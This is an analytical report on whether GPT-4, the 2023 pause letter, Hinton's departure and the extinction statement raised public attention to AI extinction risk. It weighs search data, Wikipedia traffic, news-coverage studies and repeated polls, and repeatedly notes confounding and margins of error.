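The model can't separate the effect of the letter from that of Yudkowsky's essay in Time, whatever the half-life, because the two appeared on the same day and their modeled spikes start and shrink together. If they add 60 points between them, the letter could account for all 60, for 30, or for none, and the predicted figures for 29 March and every day after it would be the same.

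Google's charts for periods of 30 days or more divide days by universal time. The essay went up at 10:01 p.m. universal time, so most of its first readers would count towards 30 March, which helps a little in separating its effect from the letter's. But with a seven-day half-life, a spike loses only about 9% of its height in a day, so two equal spikes that start a day apart almost coincide from the second day on. Only the difference between the two days' figures could help separate them, and people who heard about the letter a day late would produce the same difference. Hourly data might show a jump when the essay was published, but would not show how many of its readers came to it because of the letter.

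#### What weekly figures hide

Although the four main events fall in four different weeks, the apparent size of an event in weekly data depends on the weekday it begins. For example, a spike of 30 points that begins on Wednesday 29 March and has a three-day half-life would raise the average for its own week, counted from Sunday to Saturday, by 12.5 points and the next week's by 6.6. If the same spike had begun on the Sunday of that week, it would have raised the first week's average by 16.7 points, a third more.

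Weekly figures also cannot show whether attention began to rise before or after an event. If searches were already climbing on 27 March, the letter could not have started the climb, but the figure for the week of 26 March to 1 April would look the same either way. AutoGPT also came out that week, so the weekly figure cannot separate its effect from the letter's.

### Wikipedia readers, week by week

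Wikipedia page views are a useful check on Google Trends because they are actual counts, with no sampling or rescaling. Grantham-Philips (2023) reported in *Wikipedia’s most-viewed articles in 2023 reflect the public’s new-found obsession with AI* that the ChatGPT article was the most-read English Wikipedia article of 2023, with 49.5 million views by 28 November. Volunteer editors publish weekly figures for the most popular articles.

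| Week (2023) | Views of the ChatGPT article | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 19–25 February | 1,123,325 | |
| 26 February–4 March | 1,156,469 | |
| 5–11 March | 1,314,137 | |
| 12–18 March | At most 1,486,094 | GPT-4 |
| 19–25 March | 1,774,068 | |
| 26 March–1 April | 2,102,375 | Pause letter, Time essay, AutoGPT |
| 2–8 April | 1,957,207 | |
| 9–15 April | 1,699,710 | |
| 16–22 April | 1,720,995 | |
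| 23–29 April | 2,150,517 | |
| 30 April–6 May | 1,683,770 | Hinton's departure, White House meeting |
| 7–13 May | 1,759,107 | |
| 14–20 May | 1,575,194 | Altman's Senate testimony |
| 21–27 May | 1,506,373 | |

The figure for GPT-4's week is an upper limit. *Who died?* (Igordebraga, Max BuddyRoo and TheJoebro64, 2023) lists the ten most-read articles of that week, which the Oscars dominated, and ChatGPT is not among them. The tenth had 1,486,094 views, so the ChatGPT article had at most that many, which would be 13% more than the week before. The earlier week's count was itself slightly inflated by a new South Park episode about ChatGPT. Even so, the release of GPT-4 did not bring an unusual number of readers to the ChatGPT article in the first five days, though some may have gone to an article on GPT-4 instead.

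Traffic then rose by at least 19% in the week of 19 to 25 March, before the letter was public. Word of GPT-4 may have taken some days to reach people who do not follow technology news. But *Long live machine, the future supreme* (Igordebraga, TheJoebro64 and colleagues, 2023) mentions other developments that week: a bug had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and rival chatbots from Google and the Chinese company Baidu were in the news.

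Traffic rose another 19% in the letter's week, to 2.1 million, and then fell for two weeks. The next week was flat, at 1.72 million views (Igordebraga, TheJoebro64 and SSSB, 2023, *Top 25 Report/April 16 to 22, 2023*). In the week of 23 to 29 April, traffic jumped 25% to the highest level in the series, although none of the four events happened that week. Igordebraga, TheJoeBro64 and colleagues (2023), in *Coronation, chatbot, celebs*, offered no explanation except that people were still interested in AI. Ordinary fluctuation, or an event that nobody has thought to credit, can therefore produce a larger rise than the one that came with the letter. This makes the rise in the letter's week weaker evidence that the letter mattered than it would seem if the series ended in mid-April.

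Hinton left Google the following week, and traffic fell by 22%. *Celebs, controversies and a chatbot in the public eye* (Igordebraga, SSSB and Max BuddyRoo, 2023) shows that it fell again, by 10%, in the week of Altman's testimony. The series in the table stops three days before the extinction statement. Deseret News (2023) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found the article's traffic "remarkably consistent" over the first half of the year, at 100,000 to 400,000 views nearly every day.

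This is poor evidence against Hinton's influence. Someone who has just read about his resignation is more likely to look up Hinton, Google, or the risks of AI than ChatGPT, which another company makes. Most readers of the article probably wanted to know what the chatbot was and how to use it. The series does show that interest in the product was high and fairly steady throughout the spring. Any study that uses "ChatGPT" or "AI" as its search term will have to distinguish a few days of alarm from that steady interest.

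### Searches about danger

Searches for "is ChatGPT safe?" reportedly rose by 614%, a figure that does seem to concern danger. The International Accounting Bulletin, a trade publication, attributes the figure to Cryptomaniaks.com, a cryptocurrency education website, which took it from Google Trends. The rise is measured from 16 March, two days after GPT-4 came out and 13 days before the letter became public, so even an accurate figure could not show which of them was responsible.

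The 614% rise is probably less impressive than it sounds. The website most likely compared one low day with the peak, since going from 14 to 100, the top of the scale, is an increase of 614%. For a rare phrase, noise could easily have moved that low day to 12 or 16, which would have changed the headline figure to 733% or 525%. It is also unclear what people meant by "safe". The bug that exposed conversation titles came to light in those weeks, and a user worried about the chatbot leaking private messages would type the same question as one who feared for humanity.

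A statistical analysis from late 2023 used Google data from 1 January 2022 onwards to study searches about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It attributes the rapid rise in interest in spring 2023 largely to GPT-4, and then to four later events: the pause letter, Yudkowsky's essay, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. Interest then fell back towards its earlier level.

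That attribution is background to the analysis, not one of its results. The analyst wanted to know whether talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased algorithms. The causal model assumes that general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and a present harm, and that interest in existential risk may also affect interest in the present harm. It also assumes that the other influences on each of the three are unrelated to one another. One can then compare periods with similar general interest in AI but different interest in extinction, and see whether searches about present harms differed too.

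When interest in existential risk rose, searches changed detectably for only four of 14 topics, organisations and critics of the AI industry, with two rising and two falling. The largest fall was in searches for "copyright", which dropped by 0.3 standard deviations when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation). The analyst discounted this result because people look up copyright for many reasons unconnected with AI. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by about the same amount.

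None of these estimates measures how much any event raised interest in extinction, because the model takes that interest as given and estimates its effect on other things. Holding general interest in AI constant would also hide part of GPT-4's effect, because a release can lead people to worry about extinction by first getting them interested in AI. To estimate the events' effects, the analysis would need to include their dates and an assumption about decay, and it would then have the same problems as the half-life model. The analysis also dates the pause letter to 22 March, a week before the public could read it.

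The analyst admits that the causal model is inaccurate, probably omits factors that influence several kinds of search at once, and provides weak evidence. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* cites a report that Google changed its sampling in January 2022 and that search volumes were higher afterwards. The analyst's data start in the same month, so most of them should be consistent, but data from 2021 and 2023 might not be comparable.

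A more recent episode is a reason to be cautious about the search terms that seem best suited to the question. Google's figures for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August, then dropped back on 2 August to their earlier slow growth. Nobody seems to have found a convincing cause. One suggestion was a European Commission consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems, but it opened on 6 June, a day after the rise, and a six-week consultation would have closed about two weeks before the fall.

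The rise also has an odd shape, because attention to news normally jumps and then fades, but this rise held for eight weeks and ended overnight. That looks more like automated searches, some of which Google says it leaves in the data, or a change in how Google processes search data. If the same thing had happened on 29 March 2023, almost everyone would have attributed it to the pause letter. Checking unrelated terms over the same dates is a partial safeguard. A change in Google's general method should affect those terms too, but the check would not detect automated searches for "AI risk".

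## News coverage: total volume against stories about extinction

News coverage can change in amount or in subject. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about AI in an ordinary week, three of them about extinction. A popular new product might double both figures, leaving extinction's share of the coverage at 3%. An expert warning might instead add ten articles, all about extinction. Total coverage would then grow by 10%, but extinction's share would rise to about 12%.

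The claim that coverage of AI exploded in spring 2023 could refer to all stories about AI or only to those about extinction. The total is easy to count by searching for articles that contain a word such as "AI" or "ChatGPT". Counting extinction stories requires judging what each article is about, and few researchers have done that.

### Total coverage rose before GPT-4

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) found 5,846 articles that mentioned AI on 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites. The articles dated from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months on each side of ChatGPT's launch. The paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but its monthly averages rose about 6.4-fold, from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. AI also became more central to the articles, with average mentions per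 article rising from 8.8 to 11.8.

Even 6.4 may be too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which they acknowledge may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles date from before the launch, so either Fox had hardly covered AI or Google returned few of its older stories. Coverage on BuzzFeed only tripled. The sample also leaves out newspapers that require a subscription, including the New York Times, which first reported Hinton's departure.

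All four events of spring 2023 fall in the second six months. The rise "after ChatGPT" therefore includes whatever GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton added, plus two days of coverage of the extinction statement. Two six-month averages can't show how much each event contributed, or whether coverage was already high when GPT-4 came out. The researchers also chart the articles over time and note a clear increase around the end of November 2022, but they give figures only for the two six-month periods.

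CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* gives more detail on the months after the launch, using data from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The center's researchers counted stories about ChatGPT in a database of online news and mentions of it in an archive of American television. Journalists noticed ChatGPT early, but online coverage did not really pick up until January and February 2023, around when BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing and Google announced Bard. Television stations began to run nearly daily stories about chatbots at about the same time. Coverage therefore picked up before GPT-4 was released, and at least four weeks before the pause letter.

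On television, ChatGPT was mostly a business story. CNBC covered it most, and the business channels covered it more than the general news channels did. The GDELT Project's undated note *OpenAI's ChatGPT Holding Steady On Business TV News Channels* describes the same split and adds that one CNBC programme, Squawk on the Street, accounted for 11.6% of all mentions across six channels. These counts measure attention to products better than attention to warnings, because they would miss a report on Hinton's resignation that never mentioned ChatGPT or its maker.

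In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 headlines about AI from UK news outlets between 1 January and 30 May 2023, which allows a comparison by month.

| Month (2023) | Headlines | Per day | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 38 | 1.2 | |
| February | 133 | 4.8 | Bing chatbot, Bard |
| March | 127 | 4.1 | GPT-4; pause letter (last three days) |
| April | 178 | 5.9 | |
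| May, to the 30th | 195 | 6.5 | Hinton's departure, White House meeting, Altman's testimony; extinction statement (last day) |

Roe and Perkins describe a slow but sustained increase, but the figures look more like a jump in February, when the number of headlines rose three-and-a-half-fold, followed by a pause and then a smaller rise. The number did not rise in March, although GPT-4 came out with more than half the month left. It fell from 133 to 127, but chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the release does not seem to have reduced coverage either.

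The daily rate then rose by 45% in April. The pause letter is an obvious possible cause, since it became public three days before the month began and people kept arguing about it. But a delayed response to GPT-4 or a run of unrelated product news would have produced the same pattern. Hinton's departure, the White House meeting and Altman's testimony all came in May, yet the daily rate that month was only 10% higher than in April. If the warnings greatly increased the amount of coverage, they did so in April rather than in May, the month with the most warnings.

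*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to providing a weekly series. It covers 24,827 English-language articles about systems such as ChatGPT, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. The researchers used software to group articles with similar text, then sorted the groups into ten topics and plotted each topic by week. Articles on companies' new technology spiked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023. Articles on regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May, which the researchers tentatively link to the White House meeting on 4 May.

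All three dates are Sundays, which could mark either the start or the end of a week. If they mark the end, the first spike falls on 6 to 12 February, which fits the announcements of Bard on the 6th and the new Bing on the 7th. The May surge falls on 1 to 7 May, a week that began with Hinton's departure. If the dates mark the start, each surge came in the week after the events that supposedly caused it. The first reading seems more likely, and it makes Hinton's departure as plausible a cause of the May surge as the White House's actions.

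Xian and colleagues give these spikes as examples, so coverage may also have spiked in late March and late May, which they don't mention. Their "regulation and security" topic is also broad, covering phishing emails, data protection and European law as well as the risks that worried Hinton. More than 3,000 of the articles came from two services that distribute company press releases, which presumably carry more about product launches than about open letters.

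### How much of the coverage was about danger

To see whether the subject changed, Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label sentences by the kind of situation they describe, such as somebody giving a warning or something being at risk. They picked out the labels connected with danger, including crime, weapons and deception. The share of articles with at least one of these labels rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's launch to 44.8% after it.

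Multiplying those shares by the monthly averages gives about 50 articles a month that touched on danger before the launch and 377 after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, the growth in AI coverage alone would have brought the number to 317. So about four fifths of the increase came from that growth, and one fifth from the larger share of articles that touched on danger.

Reports of warnings are an exception. The software found 37 in the first six months and 845 in the second, three times the roughly 280 expected if they had grown in proportion to all labels. This was by far the largest relative change in any of the danger labels. Quotations and references to leaders also became relatively more common. One would expect these increases if experts and company heads drove part of the coverage. But the software gives a school's warning about ChatGPT and homework the same label as Hinton's warning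 about humanity, and the figures again compare only the periods before and after the launch.

The kinds of danger in the coverage also changed. Two researchers each read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. In the first period, AI itself was the source of the danger in 31% or 35% of the sentences, depending on the researcher. In the second, it was the source in 64% or 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about concrete abuses such as fraud. The share about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% or 16% to 28% or 30.5%. Some of these sentences may have been about extinction, but the category doesn't separate them from the rest.

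About 1.9% of articles in each period mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. The number of these articles rose from 15 to 100 only because total coverage grew. Since AGI is a topic closer to extinction than AI in general, its steady share counts somewhat against the idea that extinction took over the news. However, mentions of AGI are a poor substitute for a count of extinction stories, because journalists can write about extinction without using the term, and the extinction statement itself does not contain it.

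Roe and Perkins's British headlines raise a similar problem. The researchers sorted them into six themes, and the largest, "impending danger", has 248 headlines, or 37%. Their examples include a headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk, one reporting Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation", and one about Altman's testimony to the Senate. The theme is broader than extinction, so 37% greatly overstates the share of headlines about extinction. Roe and Perkins also don't split the themes by month, so the danger headlines could have appeared mostly in February or mostly in May.

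#### Studies that separate extinction from other risks

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied opinion pieces published in Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. Their search returned 318 pieces, of which 74 were really about AI. Three coders divided up the 74 and sorted them by whether the main argument concerned a long-term risk, a short-term risk or no risk. Long-term risks included hypothetical scenarios as well as threats to humanity's existence, and short-term risks were concrete problems such as racial bias in face recognition.

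Of the 74 articles, 11 covered long-term risk, 31 covered short-term risk and 32 covered neither. The number of articles rose from January 2023, mostly because of more coverage of short-term risks. Coverage of long-term risks rose less. One article about long-term risk, which accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared on 18 February, more than three weeks before GPT-4 was released and almost six weeks before the pause letter became public.

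One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces about long-term risk, and no computer scientist in the sample wrote any. In a small country's opinion pages, a single author can account for more than a third of the debate about extinction, so a rise in the count may only mean that one person wrote more. The Swedish figures still show that public argument about AI can grow a great deal while extinction remains a small part of it.

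The press had also been writing about extinction for years before 2023. On 8 June that year, Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a press database for articles that mentioned AI and used the phrase "existential risk". She found over 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. The English-language total began to rise around 2017. British papers had reported on a Cambridge research centre for such risks in 2012 and on Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons in 2015.

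Her search came nine days after the extinction statement, so it covers all four events. She writes that talk of existential risk exploded in 2023, but this is her impression from reading the articles, as she gives no weekly or monthly count. Her search phrase also misses some relevant coverage. The extinction statement refers to "the risk of extinction", not "existential risk", so an article that only quoted the statement would not appear in her results. A BBC summary of the dangers named by the Center for AI Safety was also missing.

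João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their *Digital Journalism* article, reports that all three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. They also tended to present AI's arrival as inevitable and its outcome as open. The extinction statement also made the nuclear comparison, but Musk had made it years earlier. Without dates for the newspapers' comparisons, one can't tell whether journalists took them from the statement or were already making them.

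The best estimate of extinction's share comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used GPT-4o to search 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, for reports of harms or risks. They found 16,312 such articles and used the model to sort the harms into categories they had developed from a hand-coded sample of 1,060. The "existential" category covered the end of humanity, loss of control over AI and AI that works against human interests.

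Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles that reported harms, far behind societal risks such as job losses and political deception, at 50.6%. The figure was a little higher in Europe, at 9.0%, and in right-leaning outlets, at 9.1%. The overall 7.24% comes to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the articles the model processed. Allaham and colleagues kept only categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases that people had found. Even if it missed 30% of the articles about existential risks and wrongly flagged none, such articles would make up only about 4% of AI coverage.

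That share is an average over nearly three years, and it was surely higher in the days after the extinction statement. Even if it was five times as high then, at 14%, six in seven articles would still have been about something else. Extinction stories are therefore too rare to explain much of the sixfold rise in AI coverage. But the warnings could have added more coverage than just extinction stories, since the pause letter also led journalists to write about jobs, regulation and Musk.

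### Tone around the release dates

If releases alarmed journalists, coverage should have become gloomier just after them. Paluch (2026) tested this in his University of Vienna master's thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, using 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets, all containing the exact phrase "artificial intelligence". He registered his hypotheses and methods before running the main analysis, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

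Software scored each article for emotional tone, from negative to positive, and for whether its language about the future was hopeful or fearful. Paluch compared the 30 days before and after the releases of GPT-1 in June 2018, GPT-3 in May 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. He tested whether the daily trend changed, for example from slowly improving to slowly worsening. This test could miss an overnight fall in tone if the trend was flat both before and after it.

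Only the release of GPT-3 changed the overall trend in tone. Before the release, tone was rising by a statistically insignificant 0.015 standard deviations a day, and afterwards it fell by 0.028 a day. No release changed the trend in language about the future. Paluch had expected ChatGPT to have the largest effect, but it did not.

The more negative coverage in the 30 days after GPT-3's release is hard to attribute to the model, which few people outside the field noticed at the time. In June 2020, amid protests over policing, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all restricted sales of face recognition technology to the police, and such news could have caused the change. ChatGPT had no overall effect on tone, but opposite changes may have offset each other. After its launch, the trend in tone improved in left-leaning outlets and worsened in right-leaning ones.

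The thesis is reasonable evidence that a model release does not reliably make news coverage more negative. It provides little evidence about spring 2023, because Paluch did not test GPT-4 or the amount of coverage. Adding GPT-4 to the same design would not help much, because the pause letter was public for 16 of the 30 days after GPT-4's release, a period that ended on 13 April.

### The missing count

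No published daily or weekly count of extinction stories seems to cover all four dates. The table shows how close the existing studies come.

| Source | Period | Finest division by date | Separates extinction? | Events in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 31 May 2022–31 May 2023 | Chart over time for totals; before and after ChatGPT for content | No, only AGI | All four, the last for two days |
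| CJR | About six months from ChatGPT's launch | Charts over time | No | GPT-4, pause letter, probably Hinton |
| Roe and Perkins | 1 January–30 May 2023 | Month, for totals only | No | All four, the last for one day |
| Xian and colleagues | January 2018–November 2023 | Week | No | All four |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | January 2000–October 2023 | Running total over time | Partly, within long-term risk | All four |
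| Nerlich | 2005–8 June 2023 | Timeline over many years | Yes, by one phrase | All four |
| University of Manchester | June 2020–September 2023 | None | As a theme, without counts | All four |
| Allaham and colleagues | January 2022–October 2024 | None | Yes | All four |
| Paluch | 2018–2024 | 30 days around three releases | No | None tested |

The organisations behind the warnings don't provide the missing story counts. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reports wide coverage of the extinction statement, including by the New York Times, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC. A very large audience could therefore have heard of it, but the list of outlets doesn't show how many stories they ran, or how many they had run about extinction the week before.

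*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) examined how British newspapers wrote about extinction and AI takeover in the six months to 30 May 2023. It analysed the language of selected articles and did not count them by date, but its pilot study found two problems that would complicate a count. Many articles that contained the right keywords mentioned the subject only in passing, so a simple word search would overcount. A single event could also dominate the headlines for several months. If newspapers were still writing about the pause letter in May, some of the coverage that seems due to Hinton was about the letter.

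Allaham and colleagues collected articles by day of publication, so their data might be enough for a rough test. They found roughly 1,180 stories about existential risk, or about eight a week. With an average of eight, chance alone would often produce weeks with five or 11, so the data could probably show whether such stories tripled after a warning but not whether they rose by a quarter.

Until somebody makes such a count, the firmest conclusion is that none of the four events started the surge in total AI coverage, which was well under way in February. The most likely causes are ChatGPT and the rival products that followed it.

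The warnings plausibly changed the subject of the coverage more than its amount, but the evidence is thin. Some of it supports this view. Reports of warnings grew three times as much as coverage in general, and articles on regulation and security surged in what was probably the week of Hinton's departure. British headlines increased only slightly in May, when several of the most prominent warnings came. Other evidence counts against it. British headlines rose by nearly half in April, just after the pause letter, the share of articles about AGI did not change, and the Swedish debate grew mainly through arguments about present-day harms.

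A daily count of news stories could show whether the warnings or the release of GPT-4 turned AI coverage toward extinction. If the warnings did, extinction's share of the coverage should have changed little in the two weeks after the release, then jumped on 29 March, in the first days of May and on 30 May. If the release did, the share should already have been rising by the third week of March, before the public had seen the letter.

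## Polls taken between the events

Counts of searches and articles can't show whether the events of 2023 changed anyone's mind, because people can read many more stories about AI and extinction without becoming more worried. Polls could show this if pollsters had asked the same question shortly before and shortly after an event, but they seldom did. By September 2023, the research group AI Impacts knew of about 28 good public surveys on AI from that year alone (*US public opinion on AI, September 2023*, 2023), but few of them repeated an earlier question. More generally, most surveys on AI measure opinion at only one time, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* explains.

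Comparing answers to different poll questions can suggest implausible changes in opinion. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In April, after GPT-4 and the pause letter had come out, the research organisation Rethink Priorities put the share at 48%, more than five times as high. But Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and had offered fewer possible answers. Rethink Priorities (2023) suspected that Monmouth's description had led people to imagine something frightening.

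### Concern about the end of the human race

On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter became public, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might end the human race. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46% were very (19%) or somewhat (27%) concerned.

People answered this question after two others, one of which mentioned the pause letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". That could have made them more anxious. After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran another poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It moved the question about the letter later, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and asked about concern only if people thought AI could end humanity. The share who were concerned was again 46%.

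The repeat suggests that the first result did not depend heavily on the order of the questions. But YouGov made several changes at once, and their effects may have partly cancelled out. For example, leaving out the warning probably lowered concern, while asking first about human extinction in general may have raised it.

People also readily express concern when a pollster names a danger. A quarter of the second sample were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. When YouGov asked about human extinction in general, before naming any cause, 43% were concerned. But 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons, and anyone concerned about that should also be concerned about extinction in general. Some of the concern people express when asked about AI therefore comes from the question naming it as a danger.

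The choice of answers also affects poll results. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, commissioned a YouGov survey that asked voters about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated since then, reports that 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. The total, 76%, is thirty points above the April figure. But three of the four answers expressed concern, compared with two of four in April, so the increase is not evidence that the extinction statement made people more concerned.

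The table shows the readings that used YouGov's original wording or, for the second April poll, nearly the same wording.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Sample | Main events since the previous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 | No earlier reading |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% | 1,000 | None |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 | Hinton's departure, Altman's testimony, extinction statement |
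| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 | None of the four |
| March 2025 | 37% | Not given | None of the four |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 | None of the four |

The series starts too late to test the effect of GPT-4 or the pause letter. It could have tested the effect of the two May events if YouGov had asked the question in early June. YouGov ran a long survey on AI on 1–5 June, but the question is not among the 16 whose results appear in YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023). YouGov did not publish another 45 questions from the survey.

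In the next reading, on 20 November, YouGov found 43% of adults concerned, down three points. Chance could explain a fall of about that size. The margin of error on the change is about 2.7 points, with the usual allowance for weighting (counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the population), and the published percentages are rounded. There was no lasting rise in concern, even though OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman three days earlier and AI was in the headlines again.

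The YouGov poll could have missed a temporary rise in concern, because it was taken 174 days after the extinction statement. If the statement had raised concern by ten points and the effect had halved every month, only about 0.2 points would have remained by then.

Concern then fell further. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that YouGov measured it at 36% at the end of 2024, down seven points in a year, which is more than chance would normally produce. YouGov (2025) reported a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. Prompted concern was therefore no higher two years after the extinction statement than six months after it, although AI systems had improved a great deal.

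YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that 61% of American liberals were concerned that AI would end humanity, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Two other 2026 polls cannot be compared with the 2023 figures because their questions were worded differently. In February and March, YouGov asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, and *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

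In the April repeat, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65, and they were also more concerned about asteroids and aliens. If young people use AI more, their general readiness to express concern, rather than their experience of the products, could explain much of the gap between frequent users and non-users.

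#### Support for a pause

YouGov repeated one relevant question word for word in June. The question, which did not mention the letter, was whether respondents would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In April, YouGov put it to about a third of its 1,000 respondents and found 57% in favour and 22% against. On 1–5 June, it found 56% in favour and 20% against.

Hinton's departure, the White House meeting, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement all came between those two polls. The margin of error on the change is about six points, because the April sample was small. The May warnings could have raised support by five points without YouGov detecting it, but probably not by ten. Support for a policy is also only loosely related to fear, since some people may have become more worried in May and still thought a pause unworkable.

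Support for a pause may have fallen in the days after the letter. On 3 April, 69% of adults backed a pause when told about the letter and its signatories' fears. A week later, YouGov asked the same question of a different group, a third of a smaller sample, and 61% backed a pause. The drop is larger than chance would normally produce. It could mean that the letter's influence was already fading, but the second group had just answered questions about nuclear war and other ways humanity could end, which may have made a pause on AI seem less urgent.

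### Daily worry in April and June

Rethink Priorities (2023) came closest to testing the effect of the May warnings. It asked Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about the harm AI could do to them or to society. Its report gives two dates for the first poll, 14 April and 21 April 2023, both between the pause letter and Hinton's departure. It repeated the question on 2–3 June, three or four days after the extinction statement, when any effect of the statement should still have been close to its peak.

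| How much people worried | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 44% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |
| A lot | 7% | 7% |
| Nearly all the time | 1% | 1% |

The change looks as if 3% of people had moved from "not at all" to "only a little bit", and another 3% from "only a little bit" to "a fair amount". The two most worried groups did not grow.

Rethink Priorities summarised the change with the *probability of superiority*, which here is the chance that a random person from the June population worries more than a random person from the April population, counting ties as half. From the percentages in the table, the June person worries more in about 36% of pairs, the April person worries more in 32%, and they tie in 31%. Adding half the ties to June's share gives 36 + 16, or 52%. If nothing had changed, it would be 50%.

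People often describe this as a 52% chance that the June person is more worried, which is slightly misleading because the figure includes half of the ties. The effect is small. If one person in ten had moved up from "not at all" to "only a little bit", and another one in ten from "only a little bit" to "a fair amount", the measure would have been 57%.

Even the small rise is uncertain, as Rethink Priorities could not rule out that worry had stayed the same or fallen very slightly. Each poll had about 2,400 respondents. If both had been simple random samples, chance would rarely have moved the measure more than 1.5 points from 50%. But Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, an online pool of paid research participants, and used a statistical model to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered. The modelling adds uncertainty.

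The June poll also included a question on whether people agreed with the extinction statement. If they read the statement before the worry question, the poll itself may have produced some of the rise.

This is fairly good evidence that the warnings of May 2023 did not make Americans much more worried in their everyday lives. It is weaker evidence about their views on extinction. Someone who thinks of AI mostly as a threat to their job could believe Hinton's warning and still worry no more from day to day. In the April poll, worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do net harm than with expecting it to cause extinction.

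#### How likely people thought extinction was

The polls can't show whether people came to think extinction from AI was more likely, because the questions changed from poll to poll. In April, Rethink Priorities asked people to choose from a scale of words, and 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. In June, it asked for a percentage chance by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the average was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

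Other surveys are even harder to compare. In March, the polling company Public First offered six possible answers to a question about extinction within a hundred years, and the median was 1%. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2024) reported that 47.9% of Americans surveyed between May and July 2023 agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The different formats could easily account for both apparent increases: a fifteenfold rise in the median between March and June, and a doubling between April and early summer in the share of people who thought extinction likely.

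### Naming AI unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asks roughly 300 Americans, also recruited through Prolific, to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The question avoids naming AI. The nonprofit counts people as aware if they write "AI" or something similar, such as "robots" or "computers", but it does not count "technology".

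Before May 2023 the share rose from 7% to 12%. In a sample of 300, that is a difference of about 15 people. The standard margin of error for the change between two polls is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the two sample sizes. If nothing had really changed, a difference larger than this margin would come up only about one time in 20. With shares of 0.07 and 0.12 and 300 people in each poll, the square root is 0.0239 and the margin is 4.7 percentage points. The observed rise is five points, so it just exceeds chance.

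The table gives the same calculation for each pair of consecutive readings in Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

| Interval | Share naming AI | Change | Margin of error | Events in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022–April 2023 | 7% to 12% | +5 | ±4.7 | Bing chatbot, GPT-4, pause letter |
| April 2023–April 2024 | 12% to 15% | +3 | ±5.5 | Hinton's departure, Altman's testimony, extinction statement |
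| April 2024–December 2025 | 15% to 24% | +9 | ±6.3 | None of the four |
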